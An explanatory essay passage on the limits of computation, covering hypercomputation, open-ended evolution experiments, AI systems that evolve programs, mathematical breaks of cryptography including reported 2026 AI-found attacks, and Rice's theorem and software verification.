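A computer that took half a minute for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in one minute. In *Hypercomputation*, Ord explains how such a machine could solve the halting problem. It writes a 0 in a special cell, runs any program we choose, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. If the cell still contains a 0 after a minute, the program never stops.

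No ordinary computer can speed up like this, but general relativity seems to offer a substitute, because time can pass at different rates for different observers. A computer could stay outside a rotating black hole while its user fell in, and send the user a signal if its program ever stopped. According to relativity alone, the user would see the computer's entire infinite future before crossing a boundary inside the black hole, and so would know whether the program ever stopped.

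Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. Black holes slowly evaporate, so this one would not last forever. Surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature could preserve it, but the computer would then be exposed to that radiation, and over unlimited time a particle with enough energy to destroy the computer would almost certainly hit it.

They find similar obstacles in several other kinds of spacetime, though parts of their argument rely on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. In ordinary flat space, a user can gain time by accelerating while the computer coasts, but the acceleration makes the user experience heat. If the user can withstand a temperature T for a time τ, the speed-up is finite, at most e^(πTτ) in units chosen to remove the physical constants. At room temperature this allows a factor of about e^(10¹⁴) for each second, but requires an acceleration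 nearly 10²² times that of gravity on Earth.

Ruling out these schemes doesn't rule out all others. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) recommends staying agnostic about cleverer designs and says there is little hope of proving that such computation is contradictory. New physics might also make computers much faster without letting them compute new functions. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) examines theories in which matter obeys quantum mechanics but gravity doesn't. It finds that these theories would let computers solve NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, in polynomial time. Many physicists and computer scientists would take that as a reason to doubt such theories.

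Even if nature does something that no Turing machine can, people may be unable to use it. Ord gives the example of recording whether each of a series of unstable atoms decays within its half-life. If the results are random, as quantum mechanics predicts, then almost certainly no program could generate the whole endless sequence, but the sequence doesn't answer any mathematical question. If a device did correctly report whether programs halt, we could check it on easy cases, but to trust it on the rest we would need a well-tested physical theory of why it worked.

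Such a device would raise the limit on computation without removing it. In *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016) studied computers that can send information into their own past. They proved that, under one standard model of time travel, these machines could solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve if it were given correct answers about whether any program halts. That would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture. But Turing's argument also applies to programs that use those answers, so a computer with a time loop couldn't always determine whether such a program would halt.

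## Whether evolving computer systems produce novelty without end

A universal computer can run any program, but somebody still has to find the useful ones. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without a designer, and since about 1990 researchers have run versions of it on computers. Many hope to see open-ended evolution, in which new and surprising organisms keep appearing for as long as the system runs.

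These experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of whether invention runs out. Human technology has only one history, which isn't over, but a researcher can restart a computer world from the same beginning, change one condition and record everything that appears. These worlds are far simpler than ours, though, so when one stops producing anything new, its own design may be the reason.

### Tierra and Avida

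In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray put one program into a simulated computer called Tierra. The program had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. Tierra occasionally flipped a random bit, and deleted old programs when its memory filled up. Ray soon found parasites of 45 instructions, which lacked the copying code and used their neighbors' instead. Later he found hosts that resisted the parasites, and programs that took over the parasites' processing time. One program could copy itself unaided with 22 instructions.

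Ray tracked novelty by saving the successful programs and reading their code. In long runs, new ways of surviving became rare, and most later changes were variations on existing programs. The parasites were a surprise, but they benefited only themselves.

Avida, a system that Christoph Adami and his colleagues started in 1993, gives programs other tasks to do. In a 2003 experiment, programs earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the experimenters rewarded only this operation, it evolved in none of another 50, apparently because programs no longer benefited from performing the simpler operations that lead to it.

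The programs had not performed the comparison before, but the experimenters had already decided to reward it. Once a program could perform all nine operations, it could gain a further advantage only by copying itself faster.

### Counting what persists

*Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed a measure of novelty that doesn't require anyone to read the code. Each component of a population, such as a genotype, has a counter that rises for as long as the component survives. Some components survive by luck, so *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) compared the model with a "shadow" version in which selection was random. If nothing in the shadow lasts more than 100 steps, a genotype that lasts 500 in the real model probably has some advantage.

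They used three statistics to classify each system's evolutionary activity as absent, bounded or unbounded: how many components are present, how fast new ones pass the threshold for luck, and the average counter reading. In the unbounded class, significant new components keep arriving and the sum of all the counters keeps growing. They placed the fossil record in this class and argued that no known artificial system belonged there.

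Artificial systems soon joined it, but some were not impressive. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of toy models that eventually passed the test, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must involve something more. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, moved a simple ecosystem model between the classes just by changing its mutation rate. The model showed no activity without mutation, unbounded activity at intermediate rates and bounded activity at high rates.

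A more elaborate system, Geb, contains agents with evolved neural networks that can move, turn, reproduce and kill one another. Alastair Channon reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb too passed the test. In 2019 he examined how complex its agents could become. Their maximum complexity leveled off if he increased only the size of the world or only the limit on network size. If he increased both, complexity kept rising, but only logarithmically, so each equal increase in complexity required multiplying both by the same factor again.

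### When a finite machine must repeat itself

Every computer has limited memory, and this sets a strict limit on novelty. Suppose a machine has N bits of memory, receives no input and makes no random choices. It has only 2ᴺ possible states, so within 2ᴺ steps it must return to one it has already been in. Each state determines the next, so from then on the machine repeats the same sequence of states forever.

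The table shows the longest that a machine could go without repeating a state, at a billion steps a second:

| Memory | Longest time before a repeat |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 10²² years |
| 300 bits | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Most machines repeat much sooner than they have to. But if each state led to another chosen at random, a 300-bit machine, which has less than 40 bytes of memory, would still typically run for more than 10²⁸ years before repeating. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so the limit is real but doesn't matter in practice for any ordinary computer.

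Avoiding repetition is also a poor sign of creativity. A 300-bit counter that adds one at each step goes through every possible state before repeating, but each step only produces the next number.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment". They call the system open-ended if the organism goes longer without repeating than an isolated organism of its size could, and if its states follow a sequence that no isolated organism with a fixed rule could produce. The second condition excludes rule 30, which can generate new patterns for a very long time but applies only one rule.

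They tested this on rings of three to seven black or white cells whose rule could change at every step. In one version, the rule's result for a three-cell pattern flipped if that pattern was at least as common in the organism as in its environment. With an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism, 28% of sampled runs were open-ended for organisms three cells wide and 5.3% for those seven cells wide. When the rule changed at random instead, the share fell from 7.4% to 0.0005% over the same widths, and they found no open-ended runs at width eight.

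Adams and colleagues conclude that open-endedness persists in larger systems only when the changes depend partly on the organism's own state. They tested only five very small sizes, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The organisms produced patterns that nobody had a use for, and they avoided repetition only by drawing on their environment. A system with a six-cell organism, a 15-cell environment and an 8-bit rule has 29 bits, so the whole system must repeat within about 537 million steps.

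### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

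- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

In other words, the observer can always expect something harder to predict, but studying more of the past always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the overall odds, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because studying past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

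This definition excludes much worthless novelty, but it doesn't require usefulness. Hughes and colleagues count whatever an observer chooses to predict as interesting to that observer, and people can find something interesting without being able to use it. The definition also allows saturation, because each item could be harder to predict than the last even if the prediction errors never exceeded a fixed limit.

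Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. Players who study its games improve, but further training produces versions that beat them again. However, Go has a finite number of positions, so training could not improve the program beyond perfect play. Another example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network.

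### Why strong open-endedness requires undecidability

With unlimited memory, a system could keep producing new states forever. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, asked what properties such a system must have. They began with a weak definition of open-ended evolution, which requires only that the system eventually exceed every level of complexity it reaches. If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a program that lists every string of bits in order meets this definition, though few people would call it creative.

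The stronger definition uses complexity measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, is roughly the length of the part of a string's shortest description that captures its pattern, excluding noise. The definition also requires that complexity not keep falling far below levels already reached.

They call the system adapted when a short program could work out the environment from the system's state. They prove that if the system is open-ended in the strong sense, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted. If an algorithm could, a fixed set of instructions would be enough to produce the i-th adapted state from the number i. For infinitely many values of i, the digits of i are random, so nearly all the pattern in the state comes from the fixed instructions. At those values, the state's sophistication can grow no faster than log log i, which is about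 8 when i is 10¹⁰⁰. Sophistication would therefore keep falling back to these low levels, which the strong definition rules out.

So undecidability is necessary for this kind of open-endedness, but the proof doesn't show that it is sufficient. The paper's one example of a strongly open-ended system evolves programs that produce larger and larger numbers, following the busy beaver function. No computer could run it, because each step requires answers to the halting problem. The larger numbers also have little practical use. The theorem assumes infinitely many states, so it doesn't apply to any physical computer with a fixed memory.

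### Lenski's bacteria

Measuring improvement towards one fixed goal avoids the problem of defining novelty. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can make bacteria compete with their ancestors. Fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their ancestors.

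In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give them as follows, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

- **Hyperbola:** w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)
- **Power law:** w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

Both curves flatten, but the hyperbola never rises above 1.7007, while the power law has no ceiling. The power law fitted better. It also predicted later generations accurately from the first 20,000, whereas the hyperbola's predictions were too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations:

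| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The later gains are slow. According to the power law, fitness rose by about 26% in the first 2,000 generations, which took ten months. The 5.1% gain took more than eight years. On the same curve, the bacteria would reach twice their ancestor's growth rate about 120 years after the start and three times that rate after about 8,500 years.

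The power law can't hold forever, because no cell can reproduce instantly. But Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations ahead, it predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve. The data are therefore evidence against a ceiling near 1.7, but not against a much higher one.

The evidence for the power law is also weaker than the new measurements alone suggest. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalyzed the 2013 data and found that the power law accounted for 70.1% of the variation in fitness, compared with 68.2% for the hyperbola. The power law still fitted better when they measured fitness per day instead of per generation. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing curve alone does little to show which genetic explanation is right.

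Faster growth on glucose is an improvement on one measure. One population also gained a new capability after more than 30,000 generations, when it began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along. The 2015 measurements don't include this population because the standard competitions don't work for it.

Changing the goal can make progress fast again. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026), bacteria became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations when nitrogen was scarce. Lenski's populations took at least 20,000 generations on glucose to improve that much. Bacteria that spent 1,000 generations in the glucose environment did not become significantly fitter.

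### Language models that evolve programs

In the systems described so far, mutations are mostly random. Newer ones use a language model to propose changes that are more likely to work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

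AlphaEvolve has set records, but there may be little left to gain on a fixed problem. One record was for the kissing number, the largest number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six identical coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593 in 2025. Mathematicians had already proved that 900 is impossible, so the record can be broken only a limited number of times.

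*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Where it did better, AlphaEvolve had not found the best possible answer. Where the two tied, both may have found the best possible answer, or a better one may still exist.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to a program that writes software, including its own code. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system drops the proof and instead tests each altered version on programming tasks (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can return to one that looked unpromising at first.

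Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The gain is large and useful, but the run was too short to show whether improvement would have continued, and no score can exceed 100%. The system also couldn't change the language model it relied on or the procedure for choosing which versions to develop.

Later systems changed that procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising a version is from the performance of its descendants. In Hyperagents, the program can edit the procedure itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the result "fully open-ended". Letting a program edit every part of itself removes one obstacle, but only a much longer record could show that the gains don't level off.

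People still decide what these systems should achieve, and that can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals because they discovered some constraints only after seeing early results. A program could score well without being a valid solution, so the experts had to revise their request before the search produced anything useful.

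## Mathematical discoveries that create dangerous capabilities

A new codebreaking method takes far fewer physical resources to use than a new bridge design, which requires steel. An eavesdropper who records a message encrypted with RSA, the public-key cipher described earlier, already has the encrypted message, the public key and a computer. The eavesdropper lacks only a way to factor the 600-digit number in the public key fast enough, and nobody has proved that this is impossible.

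All everyday encryption depends on beliefs like this. In Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022), Erica Klarreich writes that current methods seem secure but "could conceivably fail at any moment". A discovery could break them without a new machine, exposing old messages as well as new ones. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) quotes a warning from the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later.

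Attackers could also forge digital signatures, which rely on similar mathematical problems. Computers use these signatures to check who sent a payment or a software update. Paoletto writes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography also helps protect cars and city power grids from hackers.

### Shor's algorithm

Shor's quantum algorithm of 1994 turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, we can take the powers of 5 and keep only the remainders after division by 33:

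5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again.

The pattern repeats every ten steps. The fifth number, halfway through, is 23, and 23² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. So 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24, is a multiple of 33. Neither 22 nor 24 is a multiple of 33, so each must share a factor with 33. Those factors are 11 and 3, and a computer can find shared factors quickly. Some starting numbers fail, but a few attempts are usually enough.

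For a 600-digit number, the number of steps before the pattern repeats can itself have hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could write the pattern out. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the steps at once and then apply a quantum version of the Fourier transform, which reveals how often the pattern repeats. The same approach breaks the main alternative to RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses arithmetic on the points of a curve.

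Nobody had a quantum computer in 1994, so Shor's discovery gave nobody a new capability at the time. In 2001 a team at IBM factored 15 on a seven-qubit machine, and NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still treats a quantum computer powerful enough to threaten real networks as a future danger. But Shor's discovery showed what a future machine could do, which gave cryptographers decades to design replacements. NIST, the US standards agency, invited proposals in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards, meant to resist quantum computers, in 2024.

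### A break that needed no new machine

One of the proposals was SIKE, in which each user's secret was a route through an enormous network of elliptic curves, linked by maps from one curve to another. Users published the curves at both ends of their routes but not the steps between them. In SIKE's smallest version, one user's route had 137 steps with three choices at each, so there were about 10⁶⁵ possible routes. For two users to arrive at the same key, each also had to publish where the combined map along their route sent certain points on the starting curve.

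In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, showed that the route could be worked out from these extra points. They used a theorem about when a certain kind of surface splits into two elliptic curves, which Ernst Kani had published in a 1997 paper on pure geometry. Castryck and Decru guessed the first few steps of the route and used the published points to build a surface. The surface would split if the guess was right and almost certainly would not if it was wrong, so they could check the guess before moving on to the next step.

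A combination lock with 137 dials would be just as weak if it clicked each time a dial reached its correct position. With three positions on each dial, a thief who heard the clicks would need at most 3 × 137 = 411 tries instead of about 10⁶⁵.

Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, and the largest in less than a day. NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of evaluation less than a month earlier. The theorem the attack relied on had been published 25 years before, 14 years before anyone proposed the method behind SIKE.

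So a mathematical discovery immediately created a codebreaking capability, but it did little harm because hardly anyone relied on SIKE. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. The attack still works, but nobody now sends secrets that it could reveal. A way to break a cipher is useful only against people who still use that cipher, or against messages that somebody recorded while it was in use.

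### The lattice findings of November 2026

NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve a large set of equations that are each slightly wrong. If 2a + 3b = 12 and a + b = 5 exactly, then a is 3 and b is 2. If each total might be off by one, you could still try every possibility, but with hundreds of unknowns there are too many to try. Combining equations to eliminate unknowns also combines their errors, which grow until the answer can't be recovered.

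To keep keys short, the standards build many equations by rearranging the same few coefficients. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured, and the pattern gives attackers something to exploit. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)) for a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n.

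Two hypothetical attacks show why this growth rate matters. One takes 2^(n/4) steps and the other takes n^(log₂ n), so both take 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256. Doubling n raises the first to 2¹²⁸ steps but the second to only 2⁸¹. Against the second attack, larger blocks therefore add much less security than designers expected.

The attack is useless against today's standards. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the slower growth in n doesn't directly weaken them. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

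NIST (2026) said that it "remains confident" in its standards. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether it will then need fewer computing resources than earlier attacks. It recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. It also advises combining schemes from different branches of mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE.

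### Weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, warned that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their switch.

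*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms from the lattice research. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered ways to attack some of the ciphers that internet users rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the NIST standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

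None of these statements names the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that point to widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. One expert it cites infers that the attack may run on ordinary computers. If so, the discovery resembles the SIKE break more than Shor's algorithm, but far more people rely on the broken system than relied on SIKE.

Two companies found these weaknesses independently, so other researchers probably can too, and secrecy may not protect anyone for long. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption. Her argument supports looking for weaknesses early, and she favors giving defenders time to respond before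 researchers publish an attack.

More breaks are likely. A few days before the official warnings, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unharmed.

### A cipher that no discovery can break

Even endless mathematical discovery could not break the one-time pad. Suppose two people meet and each keep a copy of the same key of random bits, 0110. To send the message 1011 later, the sender flips each message bit that lines up with a 1 in the key and gets 1101. The receiver flips the same positions and recovers 1011.

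An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext 1101 learns only that the message has four bits. The message was 0000 if the key was 1101, or 1111 if the key was 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages matches exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely. A faster computer or a new theorem can't help, because the ciphertext doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the messages.

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a perfectly secret cipher needs a key at least as long as the message. For example, if a four-bit message is encrypted with a three-bit key, an eavesdropper could try all eight keys and get at most eight possible messages, which would rule out at least half of the 16 possible four-bit messages.

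The two people must also never use the same key twice. If they do, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages to cancel out the key and see where the original messages differ. American codebreakers read some Soviet spy messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had duplicated some of the pads.

For two people who can meet, the one-time pad is fairly practical today. A one-terabyte drive full of random bits would cover about four years of continuous speech at 64,000 bits a second. But a million people who all wanted to be able to talk privately with each other would need about 500 billion separate pads. Ordinary ciphers avoid this by protecting any amount of traffic with a short key, but they rely on a problem that people believe is hard but have not proved to be.

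Strangers who can communicate only over a tapped line have no equivalent. Suppose they have a method that always gives both of them the same key, starting from private random choices. The eavesdropper has a record of every message they exchanged, and could in principle find the key as follows:

1. Go through all the private choices the first person could have made.
2. Stop at any choice that would have led to the recorded messages.
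3. Work out which key the first person would have got from it.

This must be the right key, even if the first person made a different choice. The second person would have seen the same messages either way and ended up with the same key, and the method always gives both people matching keys. The strangers can therefore keep their key secret only if the search takes too long.

Deriving keys from entangled particles, as described earlier, partly solves this problem. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Cryptography* lists experiments from 2022 that were the first to show this can work even with devices the users don't trust. However, the strangers still need to verify that they are connected to each other and not to an impostor, which requires either a secret they already share or a digital signature.

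### Five ways the story could end

Whether strangers can communicate securely depends on which problems are hard. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds. In some of them, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, at least for ordinary computers.

| World | What is true there | What protects secrets |
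|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | One-time pads and physical security |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but hard examples are themselves hard to find | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard examples are easy to find, but there are no one-way functions | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Also short shared keys |
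| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Also public keys, so strangers can exchange secrets |

Cryptographers need a problem that the intended reader can solve and an eavesdropper can't, so hard problems alone are not enough. Impagliazzo illustrates this with a schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In Heuristica, the teacher might spend a week finding a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but the teacher can't solve them either.

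Exactly one of these descriptions is correct, and no discovery can change which one. In *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Computational Complexity, 2004), Lance Fortnow guessed that most computer scientists would choose Cryptomania or Minicrypt.

In Algorithmica, a fast method for all NP problems would break every public-key system and every cipher with a short key, leaving little for later discoveries to break. In Minicrypt, people could eventually break every public-key system, but ciphers with shared keys could last. In Cryptomania, at least one public-key system is safe, and once everyone used it, attacks on the others would no longer matter. But without a proof that the system was safe, nobody would know that they had reached that point. Codebreakers could therefore keep finding new attacks forever, but the attacks would keep doing damage only if people kept relying on ciphers that can be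 broken.

Impagliazzo deliberately ignored how fast the algorithms would be in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps even when n is 2. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow also points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. He believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

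Fortnow would still welcome a practical algorithm for NP problems because, although it could break codes, it could also help cure diseases. Gasarch, who writes the blog with him, replied that civilization would first have to get through a period with broken cryptography, and doubted it would come out in good shape.

### Could a theorem be a black ball?

That raises the possibility of a mathematical black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom adds that people can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't undo an invention. He argues that humanity has so far avoided a black ball mainly through luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, turned out to need materials that are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

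"By default" refers to a world much like the present one, in which police can't reliably stop every small group, no authority can reliably restrain states, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

A sudden failure of all public-key cryptography would probably fall short of that. Attackers could forge payments and software updates, sometimes with deadly results. But banks and armies operated without public keys before the 1970s, and they could again deliver shared keys by courier. If the shared-key ciphers survived, longer keys would protect them against quantum search. The damage would depend heavily on how much warning people had. They have had decades to prepare since Shor's algorithm was published, but they might have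 no warning if a state found a practical attack and kept it secret.

Outside cryptography, mathematics usually removes only one of many obstacles to a dangerous capability. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in a few pages that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was far too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was feasible. The United States still had to build factories to produce the bomb material, which accounted for most of the roughly $2 billion it spent on the Manhattan Project.

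Software can also help identify possible chemical weapons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and that it generated 40,000 possibly toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of them. Producing a weapon from such a list would still require ingredients, equipment and skill, all of which governments can try to control.

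A mathematical discovery can do more harm by itself when other people have already built the machines an attacker would need. For example, an attacker who can forge commands to a power grid can use the grid's own equipment to do the damage. A broken cipher can therefore do more harm as people connect more machinery to networks.

A practical algorithm for all NP problems is a more plausible black ball than a method that only breaks codes. Impagliazzo expected such an algorithm to let computers learn from examples to do any task people can do. It would therefore speed up the design of weapons and almost everything else, although somebody would still have to build the weapons.

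Deutsch's universal constructor would do even that work. A civilization that had one could make any weapon physics allows from a program and enough raw material, so a single file could be a black ball. The constructor's owners would badly need a way to tell what a program would do before they ran it.

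## Rice's theorem and the limits of certifying software as safe

The owners of a universal constructor would want a checker that reads any program and reports whether it is safe to run. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no checker of this kind can be right about every program. His theorem covers any property that meets two conditions:

- It depends only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input.
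- Some programs have it and others don't.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as computing the square of any number. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem does not apply to being under 100 lines long, because that is a property of the program's text, and a computer can count the lines.

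The proof shows that a checker for any such property would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always recognize programs that compute squares, and we want to know whether program A halts on input i. We write a new program, T, that takes a number n and does the following:

1. It runs A on i and ignores the result.
2. It outputs n × n.

If A halts, T computes squares. If A runs forever, T never reaches the second step, so it outputs nothing. We could therefore use the checker's answer about T to determine whether A halts, which no algorithm can do in every case.

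The same trick works for every other property that Rice's theorem covers. If a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, we choose a program B that has it and change step 2 to "run B on n". T then has the property exactly when A halts. If the endless program has the property, we choose a B that lacks it, and T then lacks the property exactly when A halts. Safety is an example of the second case. The endless program never outputs anything, including a command to open a floodgate, so B would be a program that outputs that command.

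### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for judging all programs, but particular programs can still be easy to judge. A short proof can cover endlessly many runs. Suppose a program reads a file piece by piece and uses a marker to track its position. Before each read, it limits the request to the number of bytes left. The marker starts inside the file, and a read that begins with the marker inside the file can't move it past the end. So the marker never passes the end, however many reads there are.

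A checker can also avoid approving any unsafe program by rejecting everything it can't prove safe. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject any program that might add a number to a name, even if the faulty line would never run. Such a checker must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, we could give it a list of those exceptions and it would then always be right, which Rice's theorem rules out.

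Programmers can reduce this loss by writing a proof along with the program. They usually know why their program should work, and checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one.

Real computers have finite memory, so questions about their behavior are decidable, but brute force is usually too slow. A program that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A proof can be far quicker. Suppose a program flips every bit of its input and then flips them all back. Because the program treats every bit alike, checking that a 0 comes back as 0 and a 1 as 1 is enough to prove that it returns every input unchanged.

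### What engineers have verified

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory). In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the kernel's size as about 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work. The developers assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions worked correctly.

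CompCert, a verified compiler for C, addresses the assumption about compilers. Its proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the original C program allows, though the original may still be wrong. The method, as Tolmach and Klaus outline it, is to prove that the compiler translates each kind of instruction correctly and then extend this to whole programs by induction. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues reported using randomly generated programs to find more than 325 bugs in C compilers. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that its proof didn't cover.

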